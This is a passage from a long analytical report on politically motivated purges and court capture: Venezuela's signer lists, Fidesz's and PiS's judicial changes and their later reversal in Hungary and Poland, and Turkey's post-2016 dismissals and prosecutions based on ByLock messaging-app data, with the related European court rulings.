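Signers might have lost income even if they had not been punished. In the paper's model, the estimate equals −P + K × Cov(Y, T), where P is the punishment for signing, Y is the income change a person could expect if Chávez stayed, T is how much that person disliked him, and K is a positive constant. If people who stood to lose more under Chávez also disliked him more, the covariance is negative and the estimate exaggerates the punishment. To test this, the researchers looked at non-signers who had more schooling or worked in occupations and industries where many people had signed. These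 non-signers had no clear fall in earnings in 2005 and 2006, so a general downturn for educated or opposition-leaning workers is an unlikely explanation.

Other weaknesses remain:

- The public survey files left out birth dates from late 2004, so the researchers could identify people after that only through earlier interviews. Many households dropped out between rounds, and people who moved after losing a job may be missing.
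- Third-petition signers' earnings had already slipped by about 3 percent in 2003 and 2004. Early use of Tascón's list might explain this, but so might something unrelated to either list.
- The estimate is relative. If non-signers took the jobs that signers lost, the gap overstates the loss to signers alone.
- Nobody recorded the lookups. In a separate 2008 survey of 1,248 people, a tenth of those who had changed jobs since 2002 said politics had played a part, but that was only about 17 people.

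The researchers also estimate that pushing people into less suitable jobs cost the economy about 3 percent of GDP. This estimate is much less reliable, because it assumes employers lost as much as workers did.

### What the program could not do

Maisanta stored records and did not make predictions. It could not identify an opponent who had stayed at home, or show whether someone who signed in 2003 had since changed their mind. It also did not show whether the electoral authority had questioned a signature, so a victim of forgery looked the same as a genuine signer. FOGADE's staff had to grade their colleagues' politics themselves, a task AI could now attempt using messages and social media posts. The program could not dismiss anyone, and an employee like Graciani could still refuse to use it.

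Later purges relied on new data. During another recall drive in 2016, the tax agency dismissed Mayela Rujano after 23 years, and her supervisor told her, "This is a second Tascón list," according to Human Rights Watch's *Venezuela recall supporters fired* (2016). Also in 2016, Turkey began dismissing officials based on data from a messaging app. After Venezuela's 2024 election, public employees lost their jobs for "liking" an opposition leader's posts, according to the European Union asylum agency's *Current and former government employees who support the opposition*. People also sent human resources departments screenshots of critical messages.

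## Hungary and Poland: how courts were captured by statute, and the attempts to restore them

Chávez's supporters took over Venezuela's highest court with one law and a simple majority. In Hungary and Poland, the process took years and many more statutes, and it faced challenges in EU courts because both countries belong to the European Union. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won enough seats in 2010 to rewrite the constitution. Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS), which took office in 2015, had only an ordinary majority and worked around a constitution it could not change. Voters have since removed both governments. What their successors have been able to repair depends largely on how each government took control of the courts.

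### Hungary: new rules for the Constitutional Court

Fidesz and its Christian Democrat allies won about 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats in April 2010. Orbán called this a "revolution at the voting booths" and took it as a mandate for sweeping reform (Sadurski 2026, *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*). His supporters could point out that Hungary had never formally replaced its 1949 constitution, although the negotiators who ended communist rule in 1989 had rewritten almost all of it. Parliament has a single chamber and the president's role is largely ceremonial, so the Constitutional Court was the main limit on a large majority.

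Fidesz first changed how constitutional judges were nominated. Until 2010, a committee with one member from each party group proposed candidates, and two thirds of parliament had to approve them, so government and opposition normally had to agree. An amendment in July 2010 gave parties places on the committee in proportion to their seats in parliament, which let Fidesz nominate and elect judges without any other party's votes.

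Parliament then restricted the court's powers. In October 2010 the court struck down a retroactive 98 percent tax on large severance payments to public employees. Within weeks parliament amended the constitution to bar it from reviewing laws on budgets and taxes, unless a case concerned human dignity, data protection, religious freedom or one of a few other rights. The government argued that a heavily indebted country needed more freedom to manage its finances. The new constitution of 2011, called the Fundamental Law, kept the restriction for as long as public debt exceeded half of GDP. The judges resisted for a while. After parliament re-enacted the tax, they struck it down again in May 2011, this time on grounds of human dignity.

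In September 2011 Hungary's Constitutional Court grew from 11 judges to 15. Parliament also lengthened the judges' terms from nine years to twelve and took over the choice of the court's president from them. Fidesz filled all the new seats alone, and by 2013 most of the court's members were judges it had chosen without the opposition. The court did have more work, because people could now complain to it that other courts' rulings had violated their constitutional rights. The same reform ended the right of any person to challenge any law, which the Venice Commission accepted because no European standard requires such a right.

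The court still annulled several important laws in 2012. In March 2013 parliament replied with the Fourth Amendment, which wrote some of the annulled rules into the constitution and cancelled the legal force of rulings from before 2012. It also allowed the court to review constitutional amendments only for errors of procedure, a rule that later protected Orbán's opponents.

Fidesz also limited what later governments could change. The constitution requires "cardinal laws", which only a two-thirds majority can pass or change, on about 35 subjects, from family policy to taxation (Gizińska 2026, *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power*). A successor with an ordinary majority would have had to govern under Fidesz's rules on all of them.

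### The retirement age and András Baka

From January 2012, a new Hungarian law lowered the mandatory retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, then the general pension age. More than 200 judges, many of them in senior posts, had to leave within a year. The government said it was giving everyone in public service the same retirement age and making room for younger lawyers. Tünde Handó, the wife of a leading Fidesz politician, had the main say over who replaced the departing judges. Parliament had elected her for nine years as head of the new National Judicial Office.

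The Constitutional Court annulled the rule in July 2012, about two weeks after the first group of judges had left. In November, the EU's Court of Justice held that the rule was unlawful age discrimination in employment. It accepted that a uniform retirement age and a better mix of ages were legitimate aims, but found the change too abrupt to be a proportionate way to achieve them. Hungary then set the retirement age at 65, with a ten-year transition, and offered the retired judges reinstatement or compensation. Former court presidents could have their old posts back only if nobody else had filled them, so the government kept much of what it had gained despite losing the case.

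András Baka, whom parliament had elected president of the Supreme Court in 2009 for six years, criticised the law. He also chaired the council that administered the courts, and his job included commenting on bills that affected judges. In late 2011 parliament passed laws that renamed the Supreme Court the Kúria, ended Baka's term when the new constitution took effect on 1 January 2012, and required the next president to have at least five years' experience as a judge in Hungary. Baka's 17 years as a judge at the European Court of Human Rights did not count towards this requirement.

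He took the case to his old court. In *Baka v. Hungary*, a chamber found for him unanimously in 2014, and the Grand Chamber, whose rulings are final, did so by 15 votes to 2 in 2016. The government had argued that his removal was a side effect of reorganising the court, but the judges found that the legislation was aimed at him. They found two violations:

- Freedom of expression: the sequence of events was prima facie evidence that Baka had lost his post for criticising the government, which would discourage other judges from speaking.
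- Access to a court: parliament had put the removal into the transitional rules of the constitution, so no Hungarian court could hear his complaint.

One of the dissenting judges thought freedom of expression protects what people say for themselves, not what they say as officials. The legal scholars David Kosař and Katarína Šipulová thought the judgment overlooked the broad powers that court presidents in central and eastern Europe have over other judges, which make those posts worth capturing. Baka received compensation but did not get his job back. In 2021 the Council of Europe was still asking Hungary for a plan to carry out the ruling.

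### Poland: a tribunal the government ignored, then controlled

PiS won 37.6 percent of the vote in October 2015 and 235 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. It could pass ordinary laws alone but was 72 seats short of the two thirds it needed to amend the constitution. The 15 judges of the Constitutional Tribunal could therefore block its programme.

The outgoing majority had given PiS a good argument by choosing five new judges for the Tribunal shortly before the election, although two of the seats would fall vacant only after the new Sejm had met. President Andrzej Duda, who came from PiS, refused to swear in any of them. In December the new Sejm elected five others, and Duda swore in four of them during the night, hours before the Tribunal was to rule on the dispute. The Tribunal held that three of the old Sejm's five choices were valid and that the president had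 a duty to swear them in. He never did, and three of the PiS nominees claimed those judges' seats.

PiS then passed a law requiring at least 13 judges to hear most cases, when the Tribunal had only 12 whose election nobody disputed. In March 2016 those 12 struck the law down. The government replied that a decision by fewer than 13 judges did not count as a ruling, and refused to print it in the official journal. The Tribunal's judgments take legal effect on publication, so the government could block a ruling by not printing it. The standoff ended in December 2016, when the term of the Tribunal's president expired and Duda appointed Julia Przyłębska, a judge the PiS majority had elected, as the new president. She let the three disputed judges sit.

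In Hungary most of these changes were constitutional, because Fidesz had changed the constitution to permit them. In Poland the old constitution stayed in force, so PiS's opponents could always argue that a judge held office illegally. This let them keep resisting by legal means, but it has also made the damage harder to repair.

### The judicial council and the disciplinary chamber

The National Council of the Judiciary (KRS) nominates Poland's judges. The constitution reserves 15 of its 25 seats for judges but does not specify who elects them. Other judges had always elected them until a December 2017 law gave that power to the Sejm and cut short the terms of the sitting members.

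PiS argued that the courts were slow, that judges had become a caste which chose its own members, and that the profession had never dealt with its communist past. It also noted that politicians help select judges in Germany and that Spain's parliament elects the judges on its judicial council. In a 2019 case from Poland, the EU's Court of Justice held that no single feature was decisive and that national judges had to consider all of them together, including how the members of Poland's judicial council were chosen and how the council had behaved since.

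Poland's own Supreme Court concluded in December 2019 that the council (the KRS) was "not an impartial and independent body", according to Notes from Poland's *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges* (2026). The Strasbourg court reached a similar conclusion in 2021. That year the European association of judicial councils expelled the KRS, the first time it had expelled a member. Waldemar Żurek, the council's spokesman, was one of the members who had lost their seats early. He won his case in Strasbourg in 2022, partly on the reasoning the court had used in Baka's case.

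The new council selected every member of a new Disciplinary Chamber at the Supreme Court, which could suspend judges, cut their pay and lift their immunity from prosecution. In November 2020 the chamber suspended Judge Igor Tuleya, who had let journalists attend as he read out a ruling that embarrassed PiS, and he stayed off the bench for two years. From early 2020 judges also risked punishment for questioning whether a colleague's appointment was lawful, even though European law could require them to examine that question.

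PiS also copied Hungary's retirement law. In 2018 it lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, which would have removed more than a third of them, including the court's president. In October 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the law, and the judges went back to work within weeks. The EU court's final judgment in 2019 rested on judicial independence rather than age discrimination. The speed of the order probably mattered more than the legal ground, because the order came before the posts had been filled, unlike the ruling against Hungary.

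The EU also put financial pressure on Poland. In October 2021 the Court of Justice fined Poland €1 million a day for keeping the Disciplinary Chamber running. The European Commission deducted the fines, eventually totaling more than €500 million, from Poland's EU payments and withheld tens of billions of euros in recovery funds. Poland abolished the chamber in 2022 and moved its work to a new one. It did not return control of the judicial council to judges, so the council kept nominating judges as before.

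### Poland since 2023: vetoes and 3,000 disputed judges

Donald Tusk's coalition defeated PiS in October 2023, winning 248 seats in the Sejm. A few months later the Commission released the money on the basis of the coalition's plans for the courts, but the main laws in those plans have never come into force. The coalition would need a three-fifths majority to override a presidential veto, which is 276 votes if every member took part. Duda did not need to veto the bills, because he could send them to the Tribunal that PiS had filled.

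The government sometimes bypassed the president by acting without new laws. It replaced the head of the prosecution service by declaring the appointment invalid, and from March 2024 it stopped publishing the Tribunal's rulings. PiS had also withheld rulings in 2016, but the new government had a better legal argument, since the Strasbourg court had held in 2021 that a panel with one of the disputed judges was not a lawful court. Still, a citizen who won a case at the Tribunal after March 2024 could not rely on the ruling, even if no disputed judge had heard the case.

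Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS supported, succeeded Duda in August 2025. In February 2026 he vetoed a bill that would have let judges elect the judicial council again. He proposed his own bill and did not rule out a referendum, while the government said it would find a way around him, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Prezydent zawetował reformę Krajowej Rady Sądownictwa. Co dalej z polskimi sądami?* (2026). By June the council had a new chair, Dariusz Zawistowski, and in the dispute over the Tribunal it had sided with the judges whom the new Sejm had elected but who could not take up their posts. It said that obstructing these judges attacked their independence and that panels without them were irregular. The Tribunal issued an order calling the council's position unlawful, as Rzeczpospolita's *Krajowa Rada Sądownictwa o nowych sędziach TK. Trybunał* (2026) reports.

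As in 2015, one camp has elected judges and a president from the other has declined to swear them in. On 4 September the Sejm elected Maciej Berek, a former minister in Tusk's government, for a term starting on 19 September. A month later Nawrocki had still not set a date for the oath and was asking for documents about Berek's legal practice, according to Népszava's *Karol Nawrocki tovább blokkolja a lengyel alkotmánybíróság új tagjainak hivatalba lépését* (2026). In an interview covered by Rzeczpospolita's *Karol Nawrocki* (2026), the president said he was waiting for proof that Berek had ten years' experience as a legal adviser, and that it was his duty as president not to accept the oath while such doubts remained. Euronews' *Polish PM urges president to confirm judges amid constitutional crisis* (2026) reports that by November Tusk was accusing him of "opting for a forceful confrontation".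 It is fair to question Berek's eligibility, and choosing someone straight from politics also weakens the government's claim that it wants a Tribunal free of politicians.

The largest problem is in the ordinary courts. About 3,000 of Poland's roughly 10,000 judges were appointed or promoted through the council after PiS remade it. Someone who loses a case before one of these judges can argue that the court was not lawful, while the person who won needs the judgment to stand. In 2024 the Venice Commission advised against annulling all these appointments at once by law. It recommended that the state assess the judges individually or in groups with similar circumstances.

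The government's bill would have settled the status of both the judges and their rulings. Nawrocki vetoed it on 30 November 2026. He said it would "divide judges into better and worse" and undermine the president's constitutional power to appoint them, according to Notes from Poland. The conservative PCH24.pl's *Rządowe zmiany w sądach zawetowane. Prezydent powiedział „nie”* (2026) quotes him calling it another step in the wrong direction. Żurek, now justice minister, replied that the president cared about chaos and not about citizens' right to an independent court, according to WP Wiadomości's *Żurek komentuje weto. "Dla prezydenta ważny jest chaos"* (2026).

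Judges disagree about the president's veto. In *Będą kary i nie ma złudzeń. Co czeka Polskę po wecie prezydenta* (2026), some told Rzeczpospolita that it was a catastrophe that would bring heavy fines, and others that it had saved the courts from paralysis. Delay favours the judges whose status is in question, because every year adds rulings that would be difficult to reopen.

### Hungary's 2026 election and the 17th amendment

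On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won 141 of the 199 seats in Hungary's parliament, according to eucrim's *Hungary* (2026). Sadurski points out that this majority owed much to the electoral system, which gave Tisza 70 percent of the seats for 54 percent of the vote. In 2022 Orbán's party, Fidesz, had won 68 percent of the seats with the same share of the vote. The rules that had kept Orbán's majority above two thirds also gave Tisza enough seats to amend the constitution.

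Magyar told five senior officials to resign by the end of May: President Tamás Sulyok, the prosecutor general, and the heads of the Constitutional Court, the Kúria and the National Judicial Office. All five stayed in office. The government was particularly worried about the president. Verfassungsblog's *Vetoing the President?* (2026) warned that Sulyok could cause a constitutional crisis if he used his powers aggressively. For example, Fidesz appointees on the Budget Council could veto the state budget, and the president may dissolve parliament if a year's budget has not passed by the end of March.

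In June, before the government had published a draft, Sulyok asked the Constitutional Court whether an amendment could end an official's term early. Seven judges asked to withdraw because of conflicts of interest, and the court's president took the case off the agenda. Sulyok also wrote to the Venice Commission. *Questions adressed to the Venice Commission* (2026), published by his office, the Sándor Palace, includes the question of whether a president whom voters do not elect directly can be politically accountable at all.

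The government published its draft constitutional amendment on 22 June, and parliament passed it on 13 July by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz boycotting the session, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok* (2026). One clause ended Sulyok's term the day after the amendment took effect and provided for a successor to serve until Hungary has a new constitution, or for five years at most. Telex's *Hungarian president signs amendment to Fundamental Law ending his mandate* (2026) reports that Sulyok signed it but protested that the presidency had become subservient to the executive and no longer checked anyone. The government had said it would start proceedings to remove him if he refused to sign. His term ended on 20 July.

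On 11 August parliament elected András Baka to succeed him. The presidency was open because a constitutional clause had ended his predecessor's term, as another had ended Baka's term as chief judge fourteen years earlier. Xinhua's *Andras Baka elected as Hungary's new president* (2026) reports that Baka was the only candidate and received 140 votes in a secret ballot. He promised to represent minority as well as majority views and to protect checks and balances.

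The same amendment removed Péter Polt, the president of the Constitutional Court, without naming him. It restored the age limit of 70 for constitutional judges that Fidesz had abolished in 2013, which ended the terms of Polt and three other judges on 1 September. Fidesz puts the total at five. Ágnes Czine led the court as acting president until 2 November, when Pál Sonnevend, a constitutional lawyer who had joined the court in July, took over. Under the restored rules, the judges choose their own president. Ten of the 15 judges then on the court had joined while Fidesz was in power, including Tünde Handó.

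| | Fidesz, 2010–2013 | Tisza, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms ended early by name of office | President of the Supreme Court; data protection commissioner | President of the republic |
| Age rule for sitting judges | Retirement from ordinary courts cut from 70 to 62 | Limit of 70 restored at the Constitutional Court |
| Who picks the Constitutional Court's president | Parliament | The court's judges |
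| Constitutional judges' terms | Lengthened from 9 to 12 years | Shortened from 12 to 9 years |
| Review of budget and tax laws | Restricted | Restored |

Other parts of the amendment reduced the number of subjects that need cardinal laws, ended the Budget Council's veto, and gave judges more influence over who leads the Kúria. They also barred anyone from sitting in parliament for more than 12 years. An earlier amendment had limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting past service, which rules out Orbán's return as prime minister. The 12-year limit applies to every party, but it affects Fidesz more because Tisza is new. Gizińska calculates that 22 of Fidesz's 52 members could not stand again.

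### The dispute over the removals

Almost everyone outside Fidesz and its allies agrees that Hungary's institutions needed repair. The dispute is over whether a two-thirds majority may restore their independence by dismissing officials before their fixed terms end, which is how Fidesz had weakened it. Gizińska reports that the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, Human Rights Watch and the Rule of Law Clinic at Central European University all supported the government's aims but opposed using a one-off clause to remove Sulyok. They thought it undermined legal certainty and would let later majorities end other officials' terms at will. They argued that even officials who had helped weaken the rule of law should answer for it under the existing procedures.

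Amnesty International's Hungarian branch said the government should have used impeachment, the existing procedure for removing a president, according to Logos Press' *Hungary returns to EU rule of law controversy over constitutional reform*. But impeachment requires proof that the president intentionally broke the law, and the case against Sulyok was mostly that he had failed to object when others broke it. The final decision also belongs to the Constitutional Court, which Polt then led and Sulyok had led until 2024. Impeachment would very likely have failed. Critics say this does not excuse the government, because a fixed term is meant to protect an official when the majority cannot prove misconduct.

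In *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President*, Chronowski (2026) makes one of the fullest cases for removing President Sulyok. In 2025 Sulyok signed without comment an amendment that let a minister suspend some dual nationals' citizenship and provided a basis for banning Budapest Pride. He appealed to constitutional principle only when his own job was at risk, which in her view showed partiality in an office that should stand above parties. She considers the removal measure acceptable because it is exceptional, openly stated and temporary. Two months after her article appeared, she became a judge of the Constitutional Court.

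She also denies that the clause was tailored to one man, since nothing barred parliament from electing Sulyok again. This is her weakest point, because the majority that had just removed him would never have re-elected him. Her comparison with the past is more useful. The clauses that dismissed Baka and the data protection commissioner are still in the Fundamental Law and set a precedent for removing Sulyok, but European courts found both dismissals unlawful.

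*Baka v. Hungary* does not settle Sulyok's case. Baka was a judge who lost his post for criticising the government, and commenting on its bills was part of his job. Sulyok was chosen by a politician for a political office, and the complaint against him was mainly that he stayed silent. Judicial independence does not obviously protect a head of state. The second half of the judgment fits him better, because he too lost office through a clause in the constitution that no court would examine. Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Politics in Action* (2026) explains that in August the Constitutional Court rejected challenges to the amendment because they asked it to review the amendment's content, which the constitution forbids. Fidesz wrote that prohibition in 2013, and Polt and the other judges facing retirement were still on the court when it applied it.

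Polt led a court, so independence matters more in his case, but a general age limit ended his term. A limit of 70 is common, and Hungary had one before Fidesz dropped it. The government could still have applied the limit only to new judges, and would have done so if age had been its main concern.

Critics on the right reject the whole restoration effort. McCarthy (2026), in *Democratic Mandate, Sovereign Duty*, accepts that Magyar won a mandate to govern, but not one to dismantle checks that McCarthy credits with helping Hungary resist Brussels. The European Conservative's *'Restoring' the Rule of Law* argues that the president's term is longer than parliament's so that new governments have to work with someone their predecessors chose. It adds that Fidesz never considered removing a president when it came to power. Fidesz did let the sitting president finish his term in 2010, but it ended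 other fixed terms early, including Baka's. The argument about staggered terms is still a serious one, and it applies equally to the Polish president, whom Tusk's supporters would like to bypass.

Supporters of quick action often have Poland in mind, where the government has proceeded mostly by ordinary legislation for nearly three years and the Tribunal and thousands of judges are still in dispute. But Tusk never had the votes to do what Magyar did, so comparing the two countries doesn't show whether patience or speed works better. Verfassungsblog's *The Case for Constitutional Disobedience* (2026), published two days after the Hungarian election, goes further than either government and argues that breaking constitutional rules may be a legal duty if rebuilding democracy requires it. Magyar did not need this argument because he had a two-thirds majority. It would be far more dangerous in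 Poland, where both sides already claim to be defending the constitution against the other.

The complaints about procedure are the hardest for the government to answer because they come from people who wanted it to succeed. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Draft 17th Amendment to the Fundamental Law* (2026) said full compliance with the rules on lawmaking was indispensable, so that officials who had dismantled the rule of law could not use procedural arguments to obstruct its return. It also asked for a longer public consultation. ConstitutionNet's *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* holds that Sulyok's conduct could justify removing him, but that the government should have explained why and what alternatives it had considered. In its official explanation, the government did little more than cite an extraordinary mandate from voters, as Orbán had done in 2010.

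Hartwich (2026), in *Using Orbán tactics to purge opponents is wrong way to clean up Hungary*, thought Magyar should have waited another six weeks for the Venice Commission's opinion on the constitutional amendment to remove President Sulyok, and that the commission might well have approved it. Magyar said the commission's delegation raised no criticism of the amendment when it visited Budapest on 2 July, according to Telex's *Venice Commission delegation voiced no criticism of constitutional amendment to remove President* (2026). The Council of Europe's official account, *Venice Commission President concludes visit to Hungary*, records only that the talks covered the timing. According to Sereg (2026), in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*, the commission postponed its opinion to October and then to its session of 11–12 December, and meanwhile the government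 had asked it to consider the planned new constitution as well. Waiting would have left Sulyok in office for at least five more months, when some of the EU money frozen under Orbán was close to expiring. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, gives that deadline as one reason for the hurry.

On balance, the amendment made the Constitutional Court stronger. The court can again overturn a tax law, and a government can no longer choose the court's president. Fidesz's changes had done the opposite on both points, and this difference is a better reason to distinguish the two governments than their stated motives. But Baka owes the presidency of the republic to the majority whose laws he must review, and another two-thirds vote could remove him as easily as one removed Sulyok. Scheppele, whose work on autocratic legalism drew heavily on Hungary, lists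 a new electoral system among three urgent priorities in an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, *Prof. Scheppele's Three Priorities for Hungary*. As long as 54 percent of the vote can produce 70 percent of the seats, one ordinary election victory can put every fixed term in the constitution at risk.

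## Turkey since 2016: judges and officials dismissed on digital evidence

The council that supervises Turkey's judges suspended about 2,700 judges and prosecutors, nearly a fifth of the total, within a day of an attempted military coup in July 2016. Governments in Hungary and Poland needed years and many statutes to change who sat on the courts. In the two years after the coup attempt, the Turkish government dismissed more than 125,000 public employees by emergency decree. Prosecutors also charged many thousands of people with belonging to a terrorist organisation because phone and internet records linked them to a messaging app called ByLock.

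### The judicial council before the coup

The High Council of Judges and Prosecutors appoints, promotes and disciplines most Turkish judges. Until 2010 the senior courts, which had long been close to the secular establishment, nominated most of its seven members. In September 2010 voters approved a constitutional amendment that enlarged the council to 22 members and let ordinary judges and prosecutors elect ten of them. The Venice Commission broadly welcomed the change. But candidates favoured by the justice ministry won the elected seats, and some were reportedly followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric in Pennsylvania whose movement was then allied with Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the prime minister.

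The alliance collapsed in December 2013, when prosecutors opened corruption investigations into Erdoğan's circle and he called them a Gülenist plot. In February 2014 parliament gave the justice minister more power over the council, including its staff and inspectors. The Constitutional Court struck down much of that law in April, but not retroactively, so the officials the minister had already replaced did not get their posts back. Turkey's government lost the case but kept much of what it had gained, as Hungary's had in the dispute over judges' retirement. In October, candidates supported by the Turkish government won most of the council's elected seats.

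### The government's security case

More than 8,000 military personnel took part in the coup attempt, according to the European Court of Human Rights in *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). They bombed parliament, took the chief of the general staff hostage and fired on demonstrators. By the government's count, more than 250 people died and more than 2,000 were injured.

The government blamed Gülen's followers in the armed forces. It calls his movement the Fethullahist Terrorist Organisation, or FETÖ. The movement denies involvement. Turkish courts have found that it spent decades placing members in the state, and that these members used code names, obtained exam questions in advance and tapped officials' phones. In 2015 two judges ordered the release of 63 detained suspects. The Court of Cassation, the highest court for criminal appeals, later found that the judges had acted on a coded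 instruction from Gülen, published on a website linked to the movement.

A government that believes some of its judges and officers take orders from a secret network has good reason not to leave them in place during a long disciplinary process. Neither the Strasbourg court nor the Venice Commission disputed that Turkey faced a real emergency, but both objected to how it chose the people to punish.

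### Dismissal by list

The first emergency decree, dated 22 July 2016, allowed judges to be dismissed if they were considered to belong to, or merely have a link with, a group that the National Security Council had judged harmful. Later decrees applied similar wording to other officials. The Council of Europe, summarising the Venice Commission's opinion, said this idea of a link was too loose to raise reasonable doubt about someone's loyalty.

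Ministers attached lists of names to the decrees. On 1 September they dismissed 50,875 civil servants, including 28,163 from the education ministry, mostly teachers. The commission that Turkey later set up to review the decrees counted 125,678 dismissals in all. The Venice Commission's *Turkey* (2016) found that the lists cited no verifiable evidence about individuals, and that they had appeared too quickly for even minimal procedural safeguards.

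The intelligence service had been sharing ByLock data with the police and other institutions since May 2016. But because the dismissal lists included no reasons, outsiders cannot tell how many of the names came from the app.

Judges had to dismiss one another. The Constitutional Court removed two of its own members on 4 August 2016, according to *Firing Bench Mates*, a study of the decision. The court relied partly on what it called information from their social circle and on the other members' shared impression of them. In the lower courts, the High Council dismissed more than 2,800 judges and prosecutors in a single decision that month. By June 2017 the authorities had arrested 2,581 judges and prosecutors.

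The Court of Cassation, which would decide what ByLock evidence proved, had also changed. Two weeks before the coup attempt, parliament passed a law to end the terms of most of the court's members and reduce the number of seats. The law took effect on 23 July, and the High Council then chose which members would stay.

### How ByLock became proof of membership

ByLock appeared in app stores in early 2014. It encrypted messages, calls and emails. Users could not search for one another by name, so they had to exchange codes first. In early 2016 Turkey's National Intelligence Agency got into the app's main server, in Lithuania. The agency recovered about 17 million messages and judged that some 15 million concerned the movement's activities.

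The server held 215,092 registrations, but the app had never asked for anyone's real name. Investigators identified people in two steps:

1. They worked out from the server's logs which nine internet addresses ByLock had used.
2. They searched Turkish phone and internet companies' traffic records for connections to those addresses, then looked up the subscriber behind each connection.

The method had a serious gap because ByLock's administrator blocked many Turkish addresses in November 2014. Users in Turkey then had to connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides where a connection comes from. Investigators could trace only connections made before the block or while the VPN was off, so they were probably better at finding careless users than careful ones. A traffic record also identifies whoever pays for the line, who may not be the person using the phone.

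On 5 October 2016 the deputy head of the High Council publicly called ByLock "our strongest evidence" and said only members of the organisation could have used it. No court had yet ordered an examination of the data. The council had just dismissed thousands of judges, and the remaining judges now knew it expected them to treat ByLock use as proof of membership.

The Court of Cassation set the precedent in April 2017, when it convicted the two judges who had ordered the 63 releases. It held that only members of the organisation used ByLock, and that the dates and number of someone's connections, and the address they came from, could show that the person was a member. It treated the messages themselves as useful mainly for working out the person's rank. Courts then applied the precedent to teachers and clerks, although it came from an unusually strong case in which the defendants were senior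 insiders and there was other evidence against them.

Some evidence supported the claim that only members of Gülen's movement used ByLock. Investigators identified 53 of the first 100 users, who included Gülen's private secretary and 15 former police intelligence officers. Of 8,723 people charged with belonging to the movement's secret structure in the police, 5,922 had used the app. A British forensics firm working for the justice ministry also thought it had served a specific group. But people had downloaded it more than 100,000 times from Google's store, where nobody checked who they were, and two experts for the defence found most of its supposedly special features in ordinary messaging apps. The evidence shows that many of the movement's members used ByLock, but not that every user was a member.

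### What defendants could not check

Defendants received reports about the ByLock data but not the data. The police said in 2020 that they could not separate one person's raw records without processing them first, and that the full set contained information about many other suspects. These are understandable reasons for not handing over everything, but they do not explain why courts refused to let an independent expert examine the data.

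The intelligence agency had kept the data for most of a year before giving it to prosecutors in December 2016. A Dutch IT company that studied the agency's technical report found no hash values (digital fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed) and no record of who had handled the data. Prosecutors stored a fingerprinted copy, but the fingerprint could only show that nobody had altered the data after it reached them.

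### The 11,480 people wrongly linked to the app

In March 2017 the intelligence agency sent prosecutors an updated list of 129,862 ByLock users. Some people on the lists insisted they had never heard of the app. That year defence lawyers and independent forensic experts compared these people's traffic records and phones, and found that other apps had been contacting ByLock's server without the owners' knowledge. The prosecutors investigated and reached the same conclusion. Software called Mor Beyin ("Purple Brain") had redirected to the server people who used certain apps, mainly religious ones.

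On 28 December 2017 the authorities removed 11,480 people from the list, equal to about 9 percent of the March total. Turkey's Constitutional Court later said the movement had created Mor Beyin to hide its real users and discredit the evidence. If so, an adversary could manufacture a connection, which is another reason not to treat one as proof.

The Court of Cassation tightened its rules for proving that a defendant had used ByLock. In April 2019 it overturned a conviction because investigators had found traffic records but no ByLock user number for the defendant, who might therefore have connected by accident. The ruling addressed the risk of wrongly identifying someone as a user, but it did not change the rule that a genuine user was a member of a terrorist organisation.

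### *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye*

Yüksel Yalçınkaya taught at a public school in Kayseri, in central Turkey. The government suspended him a week after the coup attempt and then dismissed him by decree. Prosecutors asked the police to investigate him and the city's other dismissed teachers only after the dismissals. In September 2016 the police reported that he had used ByLock and arrested him. They did not say how they knew. A later report classed him as an "orange" user without explaining what the colour meant.

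A Kayseri court convicted Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher, in March 2017. The appeal court asked the police for his messages but ruled without waiting for them. They arrived in October 2020, after his conviction had become final. He had sent one message, to another teacher: "Hello, I am Yüksel Yalçınkaya". He had received one that read "Hello teacher", along with some forwarded emails that praised the movement, encouraged fundraising or criticised the government.

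In September 2023 the Grand Chamber in Strasbourg found that Turkey had violated his rights, even though it saw too little reason to doubt that he had used ByLock. The server data matched the phone company's records. The judges also accepted that ByLock was not an ordinary messaging service and that using it could suggest some connection with the movement.

The Strasbourg judges objected mainly to the Turkish courts' inferring knowledge, intent and membership from use of the app alone. Turkish law makes it a crime to be a member of an armed terrorist organisation knowingly and willingly, which requires a lasting link to its hierarchy and an intention to further its aims. The Court of Cassation had itself described the movement as having seven layers, and accepted that people in the lowest two might not know of any violent purpose. The Strasbourg judges called the inference an "almost automatic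 presumption of guilt" and held that it breached the rule against punishment without law, which governments may not suspend even in an emergency.

Six of the 17 judges dissented on that point, and the majority conceded that weighing evidence is normally a matter for national courts. But it found that the Turkish courts had gone further and had in effect removed the mental element from the crime. This seems right, because even innocent messages could not have helped Yalçınkaya under the Turkish rule.

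The court also found the trial unfair. It accepted that Turkey might have had good reasons to withhold the raw data, but the Turkish judges never gave him a reason. They also did not answer his request for an independent examination or his questions about differences between the agency's lists. Finally, the court found a violation of freedom of association, because the Turkish judges had counted his membership of a legal trade union against him.

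### Dismissal first, review later

Investigators could add a name to the ByLock list by matching two databases, but anyone who wanted their name removed had to argue an individual case. A court first ordered an examination of the data three months after Yalçınkaya's arrest, and the Strasbourg court issued its judgment seven years after the arrest. AI could make the matching even faster without speeding up the hearings.

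The Venice Commission's *Turkey had good reasons to declare the state of emergency* criticised the government for dismissing civil servants when it could have suspended them. No court could have heard more than 100,000 cases in a few weeks, but suspension would have kept suspected plotters away from weapons and files just as well, and made mistakes easier to reverse.

Those dismissed also had nowhere reliable to appeal. At first it was unclear whether any court could review the decrees. In January 2017 the government gave judges a right of appeal to the top administrative court and created a commission, most of whose members it chose, to review the dismissals of other officials. By January 2023 the commission had decided about 127,000 applications and granted about 18,000. Some applicants had waited more than five years.

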